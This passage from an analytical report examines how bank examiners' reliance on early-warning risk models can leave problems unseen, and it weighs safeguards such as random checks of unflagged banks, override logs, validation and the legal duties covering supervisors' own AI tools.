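| New kind of problem (model catches 40%) | 24 | 16.8 | 28.8 |

In the middle column, the examiner does better with the model than alone only if the model catches more than 62.5% of the troubled banks. That is the share c at which 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) equals 0.6.

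With a model that catches 80% of problems, an examiner could ignore unflagged banks completely and still find 28.8 problems, compared with 24 on her own. An authority would then have little reason to worry about heavy reliance in ordinary years. With a model that catches 40%, she would have to find 40% of the unflagged problems just to reach 24.

An examiner who relies on flags can also find more troubled banks overall but fewer with a new problem. Suppose ten of the 40 banks have the new problem and the other 30 have familiar ones. Without flags, she would find an average of 18 banks with familiar problems and six with the new one, or 24 in all. With flags, if she barely checks unflagged banks, she finds 22.2 and 4.2, or 26.4 in all. The missed cases matter because other banks may be about to develop the same problem.

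Achieving the results in the last column would take a lot of time. In the early-warning example, the model left 3,572 of 4,000 banks unflagged. Checking all of them as thoroughly as before would use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

These figures assume that an examiner working alone is equally likely to find a problem whether or not the model flags it. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If a bank hides its bad loans well, both the model and the examiner may miss them. If she could find only 30% of the familiar problems that the model missed, even with full effort, the 33.6 in the table would fall to 31.2. But she may be especially good at noticing weak management, which a model based on financial ratios can't measure.

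The 10% is deliberately pessimistic because nobody has measured it for bank examiners. Chiu and Prenio list scepticism among the qualities of a good supervisor, but a supervisor who questions the flags they see won't necessarily question the absence of a flag.

### Risks that past data don't contain

A model fitted to past failures gives weight to the ratios that preceded those failures. If a new risk affects only figures that the model doesn't use, the model's estimate won't change.

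Authorities that use these tools report the limit themselves. Prenio considers it especially important to explain the limit to users when a tool replaces a step in supervision, because he worries that supervisors with the wrong expectations will lack confidence in the tool. Too much confidence could do more harm, because an examiner who doesn't know about the limit has no reason to look for problems the tool doesn't flag.

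Silicon Valley Bank is the closest real case of reliance on flags leaving a problem unseen, though the models' weakness on deposit risk explains at most part of why supervisors acted too late. Bank supervision therefore provides direct evidence of a weakness in the tools, but how that weakness affects what examiners notice is mostly inferred.

The effect may not be large, because new risks often produce familiar warning signs. Over the 160 years that Correia and colleagues studied, public accounts were good predictors of US bank failures, even though banks kept losing money in new ways. A bank that fails because of a new product may still grow too fast first, or start paying more for its funding. A model might then catch well over 40% of such banks.

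Examiners learn from the past too. They gave few poor ratings during the credit boom before 2008, so the 60% in the example may overstate how well an examiner would do with a new kind of problem.

This objection is weaker for problems that develop between two quarterly reports. A cyberattack or a sudden run on deposits may not show up in the ratios until it is too late to help. One alternative is a horizontal review, in which examiners study the same topic at several banks at once. Barr (2025), in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, argues that these reviews can reveal emerging risks that would otherwise go undetected. Examiners don't need data on past runs to compare how ten banks would handle one, but someone first has to think of the topic.

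### A model that never learns what it missed

Developers can fit a model only to recorded outcomes. If examiners look closely at flagged banks and briefly at the rest, they will record most of the problems at the flagged banks but few of those at the others. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

In the example of the new kind of problem, the examiner finds 16.8 troubled banks, 14.4 of them flagged. The authority's records therefore show that the model flagged 86% of known problems, although it flagged only 40% of all the troubled banks. The other 23.2 troubled banks are recorded as sound. If developers then refit the model to those records, it will learn to rate similar banks as safe.

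The authority could not detect this from its records alone, because a poor model used by careless examiners would appear as accurate as a good model used by careful ones. Suppose instead that the model catches 80% of troubled banks and examiners check unflagged banks as thoroughly as ever. They would find 33.6 problems, 28.8 of which, again 86%, had been flagged.

The conditions for this problem exist in bank supervision. Some authorities use risk scores to decide where examiners look, and the FDIC regularly refitted SCOR to examiners' latest ratings. But these are separate systems at different authorities, and the idea that a model becomes worse because examiners followed its earlier flags is an inference that none of the accounts demonstrates.

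US law provides some protection by requiring examiners to visit every bank at least every 12 or 18 months, with or without a flag. These visits give every bank a rating that developers can use. Failures are also hard to hide forever, so developers of a model that predicts failure will eventually learn about most of the cases it missed.

The protection is weaker when the recorded outcome depends on how thoroughly examiners looked. If a low score from a planning model such as BETR leads them to read too few loan files, they may rate the bank too highly, and a model fitted to those ratings will reproduce the error. Using bank failures as the outcome instead avoids this, but supervisors may then discover the error several years late.

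The FDIC plans fewer targeted reviews and fewer examiners for banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The FDIC has also made consumer compliance examinations less frequent at many smaller banks. If the remaining examiners increasingly use flags to decide where to look, developers will have fewer results obtained independently of the flags to learn from.

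### Banks that adjust what they report

A bank that knows what triggers a flag can try to avoid it. In the invented two-ratio model, for example, the office lender could lower its score by extending only some of its weak loans. If the authority flagged every bank that scored above 10%, cutting the overdue share from 5% to 3% would lower the lender's score from 27% to just under 10% and remove the flag.

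The lender might not need inside information to do this. Collier and colleagues published SCOR's 12 ratios and its threshold in 2003, and any experienced banker could guess that overdue loans count against a bank.

There is good evidence that banks understate their risk when they benefit from it. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) compared banks' estimates of their trading risk with their later losses. When a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its estimates much more often in the following quarter. A bank short of capital has a reason to report low risk, because higher reported risk raises the capital it must hold.

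A model can also be wrong even when its figures are accurate. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied US subprime mortgages that lenders had packaged and sold to investors. As this practice spread, lenders increasingly ignored information about borrowers that they did not have to report to investors. Borrowers with the same reported characteristics became riskier, and a model fitted to earlier loans predicted too few defaults. The study is about mortgage lending, but a supervised bank could similarly improve the ratios that an authority measures while taking more risk elsewhere.

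Supervisors also receive returns that are wrong. Correia and colleagues found that banks often report larger losses after an examination. Orrick's *FDIC releases audit of causes and response to January 2025 community bank* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a savings bank that failed in January 2025. Examiners found that the bank's core financial system omitted at least $20.7 million in certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term savings account. The bank had no corresponding assets, and recording the deposits wiped out its equity.

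A model using that system's data would presumably have treated the bank as solvent. The case shows why someone has to check the data, though it isn't evidence that the bank was trying to avoid a flag.

Banks are therefore known to misreport to supervisors, but we can only infer that they do so in response to an authority's tool. In Brazil, lenders reported more bad loans after supervisors followed up an alert, which points the other way. Banks can also adapt to a model in healthy ways, for example by raising more capital to avoid a flag.

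Whether problems go unseen probably depends on whether examiners still check the reports. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, criticised a US initiative that would let a bank's internal auditors decide whether the bank had fixed a problem found by supervisors. Federal Reserve examiners would no longer verify the fix independently. If the supervisor's system then marked the problem as closed, any tool using those records would treat the bank as safer on the basis of the bank's own assessment.

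Barr also warned that proposed changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe recession, would give banks opportunities to game the tests. His warning was a prediction, and he was a leading opponent of the changes.

### One product at many authorities

When two authorities supervise different parts of a banking group, one may notice what the other has missed. Suppose each has its own model that misses 20% of problems. If the models' errors are unrelated, both will miss a given problem only 4% of the time. If both authorities use the same model with similar data, the figure will be closer to 20%.

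Chiu and Prenio report that many authorities appear to be choosing the same vendor's product, which they call a potential concentration risk for supervisors, though they don't give the number. Vendors typically include their own proprietary models, and buying a complete system may make an authority's existing models redundant. Some authorities also favour a vendor because it already supplies other parts of the institution.

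Many newer supervision systems, including Hong Kong's, use commercial customer relationship software adapted to track an authority's dealings with banks. This shared software may not be the part that raises flags. Two authorities could use the same product to organise their files and still run different risk models on it. Even identical models may behave differently once each authority has fitted them to its own banks.

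Sharing also has advantages. A vendor that learns about a missed case at one authority can fix the product for all its customers. A small authority may also have no realistic way to build something better. Brazil's central bank built its system in house, but had been working on it since as early as 2015.

The trend towards authorities using the same products has been observed only loosely, and the idea that they would miss the same cases is an inference. Chiu and Prenio suggest that authorities could depend less on vendors by developing open-source tools together. Such tools would be easier to inspect than a proprietary model, but authorities that all ran the same one could still miss the same problems.

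Generative AI may create a similar dependence with less planning, because staff at many authorities already use the same few public chatbots. If a chatbot tends to omit a certain kind of caveat from its summaries, examiners in several countries could miss it at the same time, even if their authorities have never bought a supervisory tool from the same company.

### Fewer examiners who can check

Experienced examiners can sometimes find a problem without a flag. Authorities can lose that ability when these examiners leave, or when those who stay get less practice.

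Examiners' skills take years to replace. New FDIC examiners need about three years of training before they can lead an examination, according to Axios' *Watchdog warns DOGE cuts threaten financial system* (2025). Barr argues that examiners learn partly through practical experience that courses can't easily reproduce. He says the Federal Reserve needed nearly a decade after the financial crisis to build up its supervisory capacity.

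The Federal Reserve is now reducing part of that capacity. On 30 October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, announced that the supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026. Authorised posts would fall from nearly 500 to roughly 350, according to a memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Authorised posts can include vacancies, so fewer than 150 people may leave. The Federal Reserve planned to rely on retirements, voluntary departures and normal turnover, according to a Reuters report carried by Zawya. Banking Dive reported that it planned to cut its overall workforce by only 10% by 2027.

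Bowman had completed the division's reorganisation by late June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). The division may not have fallen to 350 people by then, since some could still leave before the end of the year.

The 30% figure also overstates the loss of examiners. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025), shows that the cut applies to the division in Washington, but staff at the regional Reserve Banks do most of the day-to-day supervision. In October 2026 Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would reorganise supervision into five regions. Reserve Bank staff will still do this work, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman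 Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that examiners will stay in their current locations and keep their current banks.

The Washington staff still matter for finding problems that the tools don't flag. According to Barr, their work includes identifying risks and coordinating horizontal reviews across the banking system. An examiner at one bank might see nothing unusual in its deposits, while a colleague in Washington could notice that five banks depend on the same group of customers. The cut therefore affects some of the people best placed to catch risks that no model has been trained to detect.

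The FDIC's staff fell by 20% in 2025, from roughly 6,300 to 5,000, and 797 of those who remained were eligible to retire as of mid-February 2026, Banking Dive reported. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) discusses the restructuring and warns that "unknown risks could emerge rapidly" and would then require more frequent and rigorous examinations, as American Banker quotes it.

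The FDIC's proposed 2026 budget authorised 1,337 fewer posts than its original 2025 budget, and about 1,009 of the posts cut were non-examiner roles, according to Banking Dive. This suggests that roughly 330 of the posts cut, about a quarter, were examiners' jobs.

Even a modest shortage of examiners may leave a bank's weaknesses unnoticed. Axios reports that the FDIC admitted more examiners might have helped it identify the weaknesses at Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023. Staffing problems had affected the timeliness and quality of its examinations there.

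Bowman says her reforms will help examiners detect risks by directing them away from procedural shortcomings, according to Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*. But the article also cites people familiar with the division who said that some examiners had taken her policies as a signal not to be tough on banks. Some had reportedly been sidelined after banks complained to Bowman. If that is right, even a skilled examiner who suspects a problem may say nothing without a flag to support the suspicion.

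Bowman argues that the Federal Reserve's many committees discouraged examiners from acting promptly on the risks they had identified. Having fewer committees could make it easier for an examiner to pursue a concern that the model hasn't flagged, but would also leave fewer colleagues to notice what the examiner missed.

These staff cuts are observed, but they are a policy choice rather than a result of relying on flags. They could increase reliance, because an examiner with more banks to cover has less time for the unflagged ones. The idea that examiners lose skill through lack of practice is an inference. An ECB official has named this as a risk, but no authority appears to have measured it.

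Flagging tools might even help examiners build some skills. Flagged banks are more likely to be in trouble, so an examiner who concentrates on them will see more bad loans and weak boards in a year than one who visits banks at random. But she will get less practice at noticing the first small sign of trouble in a file that looks ordinary, a skill she would need when the model misses something.

A loss of skill could also make an inadequate tool look better. Suppose that after some years the examiner in the example can find only 40% of problems on her own, or 16 of the 40. If her results with the tool stay the same, she still finds 16.8 banks with the new kind of problem. The tool once led her to miss seven troubled banks that she would have found on her own. Now it seems to help her find almost one more, although the model hasn't improved. An authority that ran the comparison only then would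 conclude that its examiners should keep relying on the flags.

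## Which safeguards could keep an examiner's judgement independent?

Explanations, validation and training mainly help examiners judge the flags they receive. Examiners can address missing flags more directly by recording their own view before seeing the tool's output and by checking some unflagged banks at random. Both safeguards take examiners' time, and the rules on authorities' own tools do little to require them.

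### Recording a view first

One safeguard is for the software to hide a bank's score and flags until the examiner has entered a preliminary rating and her main concerns. She can change her mind afterwards, but the record shows what she thought on her own. For the office lender from the first section, she might give credit risk a 3 because local rents are falling and many loans mature next year. If the tool then shows a low score, she can check it against those specific concerns.

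At the ECB, by contrast, teams see the automatic score before they adjust it. It isn't clear whether any authority hides its tool's output until examiners have recorded their own judgement. The experiment proposed earlier, in which one group of examiners judges first, would test whether this makes them more independent. Even if it doesn't, the authority would have a record of what examiners believed before they saw the output, which the FDIC lacked when it tested SCOR.

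If examiners spent 15 minutes on a first view of each bank, covering 4,000 banks would take 1,000 hours a year, or a little over half of one employee's time. That is a small amount of staff time, but 15 minutes is barely enough to skim a bank's figures, and a more considered view would take longer. Examiners in a hurry may also write something like "moderate risk", which no later result could contradict, so the form should ask for a rating and a named concern.

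The authority would also need to collect the examiner's first view before planning the examination. If a planning model has already influenced which loan files she reads, that view isn't really independent of the tools.

### Checking unflagged banks at random

A random check sends examiners to banks that the tool considers safe. Because chance picks the banks, the results can show how often the tool misses a problem. The difficulty is that missed cases are rare. In the earlier example of 4,000 banks, the model left 3,572 unflagged, and eight of those were in trouble. The number of troubled banks that a random sample should contain, on average, is:

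expected number = sample size × 8 / 3,572

For a sample of 100, that is 0.22.

| Unflagged banks in the sample | Expected number in trouble | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 300 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 500 | 1.12 | 70% |
| 1,100 | 2.46 | 95% |

These figures assume that examiners recognise every troubled bank they visit, so the real chances would be lower.

Finding no troubled banks in a sample of 100 would also prove little. If the model had missed 105 troubled banks instead of eight, the sample would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The authority could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model had missed no more than about 105 troubled banks, more than three times the 32 it caught.

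To choose a sample size, an authority has to decide how many missed cases it can accept. *Acting under uncertainty* proposes that authorities define their tolerance for the risk that action or inaction fails to achieve their objectives. If an authority could accept at most 20 missed banks, it would need to check about 500 unflagged banks and find no trouble at any of them.

US law already requires regular visits to every bank, so an American authority wouldn't need extra ones. It could pick some banks that its planning model rates as low-risk and examine them as thoroughly as high-risk ones. The main drawback would be losing the time that the model was supposed to save at those banks.

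### Sampling by risk area or loan file

Authorities can improve their chance of finding troubled banks by sampling more heavily where they suspect the tool is weak. Rapid loan growth is a reasonable candidate, since Correia and colleagues found that it accounted for much of what examiners' ratings missed. Suppose 400 of the unflagged banks have had rapid loan growth, including five of the eight in trouble. A random sample of 100 of the 400 would contain 1.25 troubled banks on average, with a 76% chance of at least one.

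If the authority is wrong about where the tool is weak, it will do worse than with a simple random sample. It could hedge by taking 80 banks from the fast-growing group and 20 from the rest, which would still include 1.02 troubled banks on average. To estimate how many cases the tool misses overall, the authority would have to weight each group's results by the group's size.

Random checks work even better on loan files because mistakes in them are more common. In the example from the section on surveys, a tool checked 1,000 loans and left 960 unflagged, of which 20 were in the wrong risk class. A random sample of 100 unflagged files would contain about two misclassified loans on average, and would have an 89% chance of containing at least one. At an hour per file, one examiner could read the sample in less than three weeks.

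Examiners can learn little about a weak board or unstable deposits from a sample of loan files. To check for those problems, they could read a random selection of board minutes in full, or look at who the largest depositors are at a few banks with good scores.

### Keeping score of disagreements

An override log records the tool's output, the examiner's conclusion and any reason she had for departing from the output. A year or two later, the authority compares the output and the conclusion with what happened to the bank. The log should include cases where the examiner's conclusion matched the output, because an examiner who always follows the tool would otherwise leave no record.

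The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is for banks, recommends comparing models' outputs with real outcomes. It adds that the comparison can also test expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it. The ECB already has much of the data for such a comparison, since it stores both the automatic score and the final one.

The log itself costs little, but an authority would need years of entries to judge how often its examiners are right in disputes. It would need about 200 disputes with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing examiners who are right 60% of the time from examiners who are right half the time. If the ECB's teams changed a third of their roughly 110 overall scores each year, collecting 200 disputes would take more than five years, and the scoring method might well change in that time.

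Outcomes can also be a misleading guide to whether a rating was right, because a poor rating can prompt a bank to recover. The authority could ask reviewers to judge a sample of old files without knowing what the tool had flagged or what the examiner had concluded.

Managers could also use such a log in a way that discourages disagreement. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists two models in development for the quality control of bank examinations, one of banks' ratings and one of their performance. The inventory doesn't describe how reviewers will use the results. If reviewers questioned only the ratings that differed from a model's, examiners could avoid questions by agreeing with the model. Reviewers should therefore also question some ratings that match.

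### Testing the tool and stating its limits

Independent validation means that people who didn't build a tool test its data, method and results. It supports judgement indirectly by showing how often the tool is right, which an examiner needs to know to decide how much weight to give a flag. The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. The 2011 guidance it replaced also listed incentives, since a reviewer who gains nothing by finding faults may not look hard for them.

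The main constraint is specialist time, which the Federal Reserve's volunteer reviewers lacked in 2022. Tools from outside vendors are harder to validate because the vendor may not share the code. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, suggests that agencies without access to the code query the tool and observe its outputs.

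Validators also need cases that examiners found without the tool's help, because records influenced by its flags can make a poor model look accurate. Random checks would help provide such cases if the sample were large enough.

Telling users what a tool can't detect takes almost no effort. For example, the Federal Reserve is piloting a model to identify banks engaged in novel activities. According to the inventory, it classifies banks by how closely they resemble those already on internal supervisory lists, so a useful notice would warn that it may miss an activity that none of the listed banks has tried.

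A general warning may not change examiners' behaviour. One made little difference in the European Commission's experiment with biased AI advice. A specific list of what the tool has not assessed might work better. Instead of "no flag", the screen could show "not assessed: board quality, uninsured deposits, unrealised bond losses", and the examiner would have to note how she had covered each item. The list would need to be short, or examiners would probably start filling it in without thinking.

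The safest rule for tools that summarise is to read the original as well. Federal Reserve staff do this with public comments on its proposals, reading every comment in full and using AI summaries only as an aid. The Federal Reserve's search engine for examiners, in use since June 2025, returns documents in their original form, so examiners don't have to rely on a summary. Reading every submission in full would defeat the purpose of a summarising tool in bank supervision, but examiners could do so for a small random sample.

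### Explaining individual results

An explanation, such as SR-SABR's schedule of risk factors, shows which inputs led to a particular score. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) discusses why such explanations are difficult to produce for complex AI models, including large language models. The paper covers financial firms' models, but authorities' own tools can have the same problems.

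Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists the limitations the paper identifies in explanations of a model's results. An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its result, and it may not hold for a wider set of cases. There is also no known correct explanation to compare it with. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. For example, the office lender's flag might appear to come from overdue loans in one quarter and from low earnings in the next, even though the bank had barely changed.

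The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* aims to build a prototype that supervisors can use to check the transparency, fairness and robustness of such models. Its partners are the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and the project was still under way as of August 2025. It also covers the AI that banks and other financial firms use, such as models that approve mortgages. An authority could presumably run similar tests on its own early-warning model, although that isn't the project's stated purpose.

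An explanation can help an examiner even when there is no flag, though authorities usually discuss explanations in connection with flags. In the invented two-ratio model, the office lender's estimated risk was 3% when it hid its weak loans, well below the 10% threshold. The software could also show that the bank would cross the threshold if overdue loans rose from 1% of assets to about 3%. An examiner who knows that the bank keeps extending a few large loans could then see that treating them as overdue might be enough to trigger a flag.

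This works well for a formula with two ratios. With hundreds of decision trees, several changes might each produce a flag, and the software would have to select which to show. The evidence on users is also mixed, since the fraud analysts described earlier used the same explanations quite differently.

### Training

Almost all the authorities in Prenio's 2024 survey offered training with new tools, but far fewer may require it. A press article on the *State of SupTech Report 2025* puts the share with mandatory training at 12%, but that figure is unconfirmed.

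Almost half of regulators named AI training and capacity building as the main barrier to adopting AI, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. Only 17% of industry respondents put it among their top six issues. But regulators may have meant a shortage of people who can build AI tools, which a course for examiners wouldn't fix.

The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* describes AI training available to all staff at the Board in Washington, including sessions on the permitted uses of generative AI. It also mentions an analysis of gaps in staff skills. Depending on the role, further training may cover how to evaluate AI outputs, which is closer to what an examiner needs than training on permitted uses.

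None of these figures measures whether training makes examiners better at noticing problems that a tool has missed. A course built around real missed cases seems more likely to help than a demonstration of the software. Examiners could read the file of a failed bank that the model had not flagged and look for the first document that should have worried them. Training 1,000 examiners for one day a year would take up the working time of four or five full-time staff.

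### What the law requires of authorities' own tools

The 2013 EU regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor requires it to give reasons for its decisions and, normally, to let banks comment first. A supervisory team therefore probably couldn't justify a capital requirement by writing only that a model had produced it. If the loan files support the same conclusion, the team may not need to mention the model.

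Requiring the supervisory team to give a bank reasons for its decisions helps protect the bank against a decision based on a wrong flag. It offers much less protection when a flag is missing, because the team doesn't have to give reasons if it takes no decision.

The EU's AI Act also covers public bodies that use AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is responsible for enforcing the Act on AI systems that EU institutions use, according to its *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026). The ECB is an EU institution, so this probably includes its tools.

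In an opinion on proposed amendments to the AI Act, the ECB (2026) wrote that it does not "need to apply the AI Act in its supervision". This seems to mean that the ECB doesn't have to enforce the Act against banks, rather than that its own software is exempt, because the opinion then discusses how the ECB should exchange information with the national authorities that enforce the Act at banks.

The Act may still impose few duties on most supervisory tools. Its strictest duties, once they take effect, will apply to high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants and deciding whether a person can get credit, and its list of these uses doesn't mention scoring banks. Heimdall is harder to classify because it helps the ECB assess people nominated for senior posts, although the bank does the hiring. The EDPS has begun to map the AI systems in EU institutions, but EU Law Live's *EDPS published first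 mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions* reports that the mapping was voluntary, so it may be incomplete.

In the United States, the OMB memorandum applies to independent regulatory agencies, a legal category that includes the Federal Reserve Board. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or critical infrastructure. For these uses, agencies must do the following:

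- test the tool before using it, and monitor it afterwards
- have someone who didn't develop it review an assessment of its impact
- train its operators regularly, in a way that is specific to the tool
- provide suitable human oversight, and a way to appeal where appropriate

These practices overlap with several of the safeguards above, and an agency can't avoid them just by having a person approve each result. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a bank probably couldn't use it to challenge a rating.

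The Federal Reserve has committed to following the memorandum. Its compliance plan also covers work that the Board delegates to the Reserve Banks, where most examiners are based, and any high-impact use needs approval from its chief AI officer. On 30 October 2026, following an executive order, the Federal Reserve changed "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" in its programme's documents, but its *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum* still refers to the same 2025 memorandum.

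The Federal Reserve classes every tool in its 2025 inventory as "not high-impact", so the minimum practices don't apply to any of them. One of these tools, in use since October 2023, rates the risk of community banks and helps determine how intensively examiners look at each one. Another sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk, as BETR does. It began in October 2019, but the inventory still lists it as a pilot.

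The Federal Reserve gives no reasons for these classifications, but they are defensible. A low risk score leads examiners to spend less time on a bank, which is hard to call a decision with a significant effect on anyone, since it doesn't close the bank or deny anyone credit. But if the score is wrong, the harm may come years later, when the bank fails. The memorandum's definition fits tools used to make decisions about a person or firm much better than those that guide where officials look.

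### Do authorities meet the standards they set for banks?

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued guidance on model risk addressed to banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes validation before a model's first use as the general practice. If a bank can't wait, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

The Federal Reserve did not meet a similar standard in 2022, when most of its surveillance models lacked independent validation. Examiners would probably have questioned a large bank with the same record. The compliance plan now describes a process for moving AI from pilot to regular use that includes validation, code reviews and security assessments. This is closer to what the agencies recommend to banks, but the plan doesn't include the number of tools that have completed the process.

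The guidance for banks isn't enforceable, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. So even if the Federal Reserve applied the guidance to itself in full, it wouldn't cover the Board's chatbots for summarising reports, which have between 1,001 and 5,000 users, according to the inventory.

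The inventory has a section on risk management, but the Federal Reserve left it blank because it reported no high-impact uses. Outsiders therefore can't see which tools that influence examinations have been independently tested. Publishing the date of each tool's last validation would show this without revealing anything about a particular bank.
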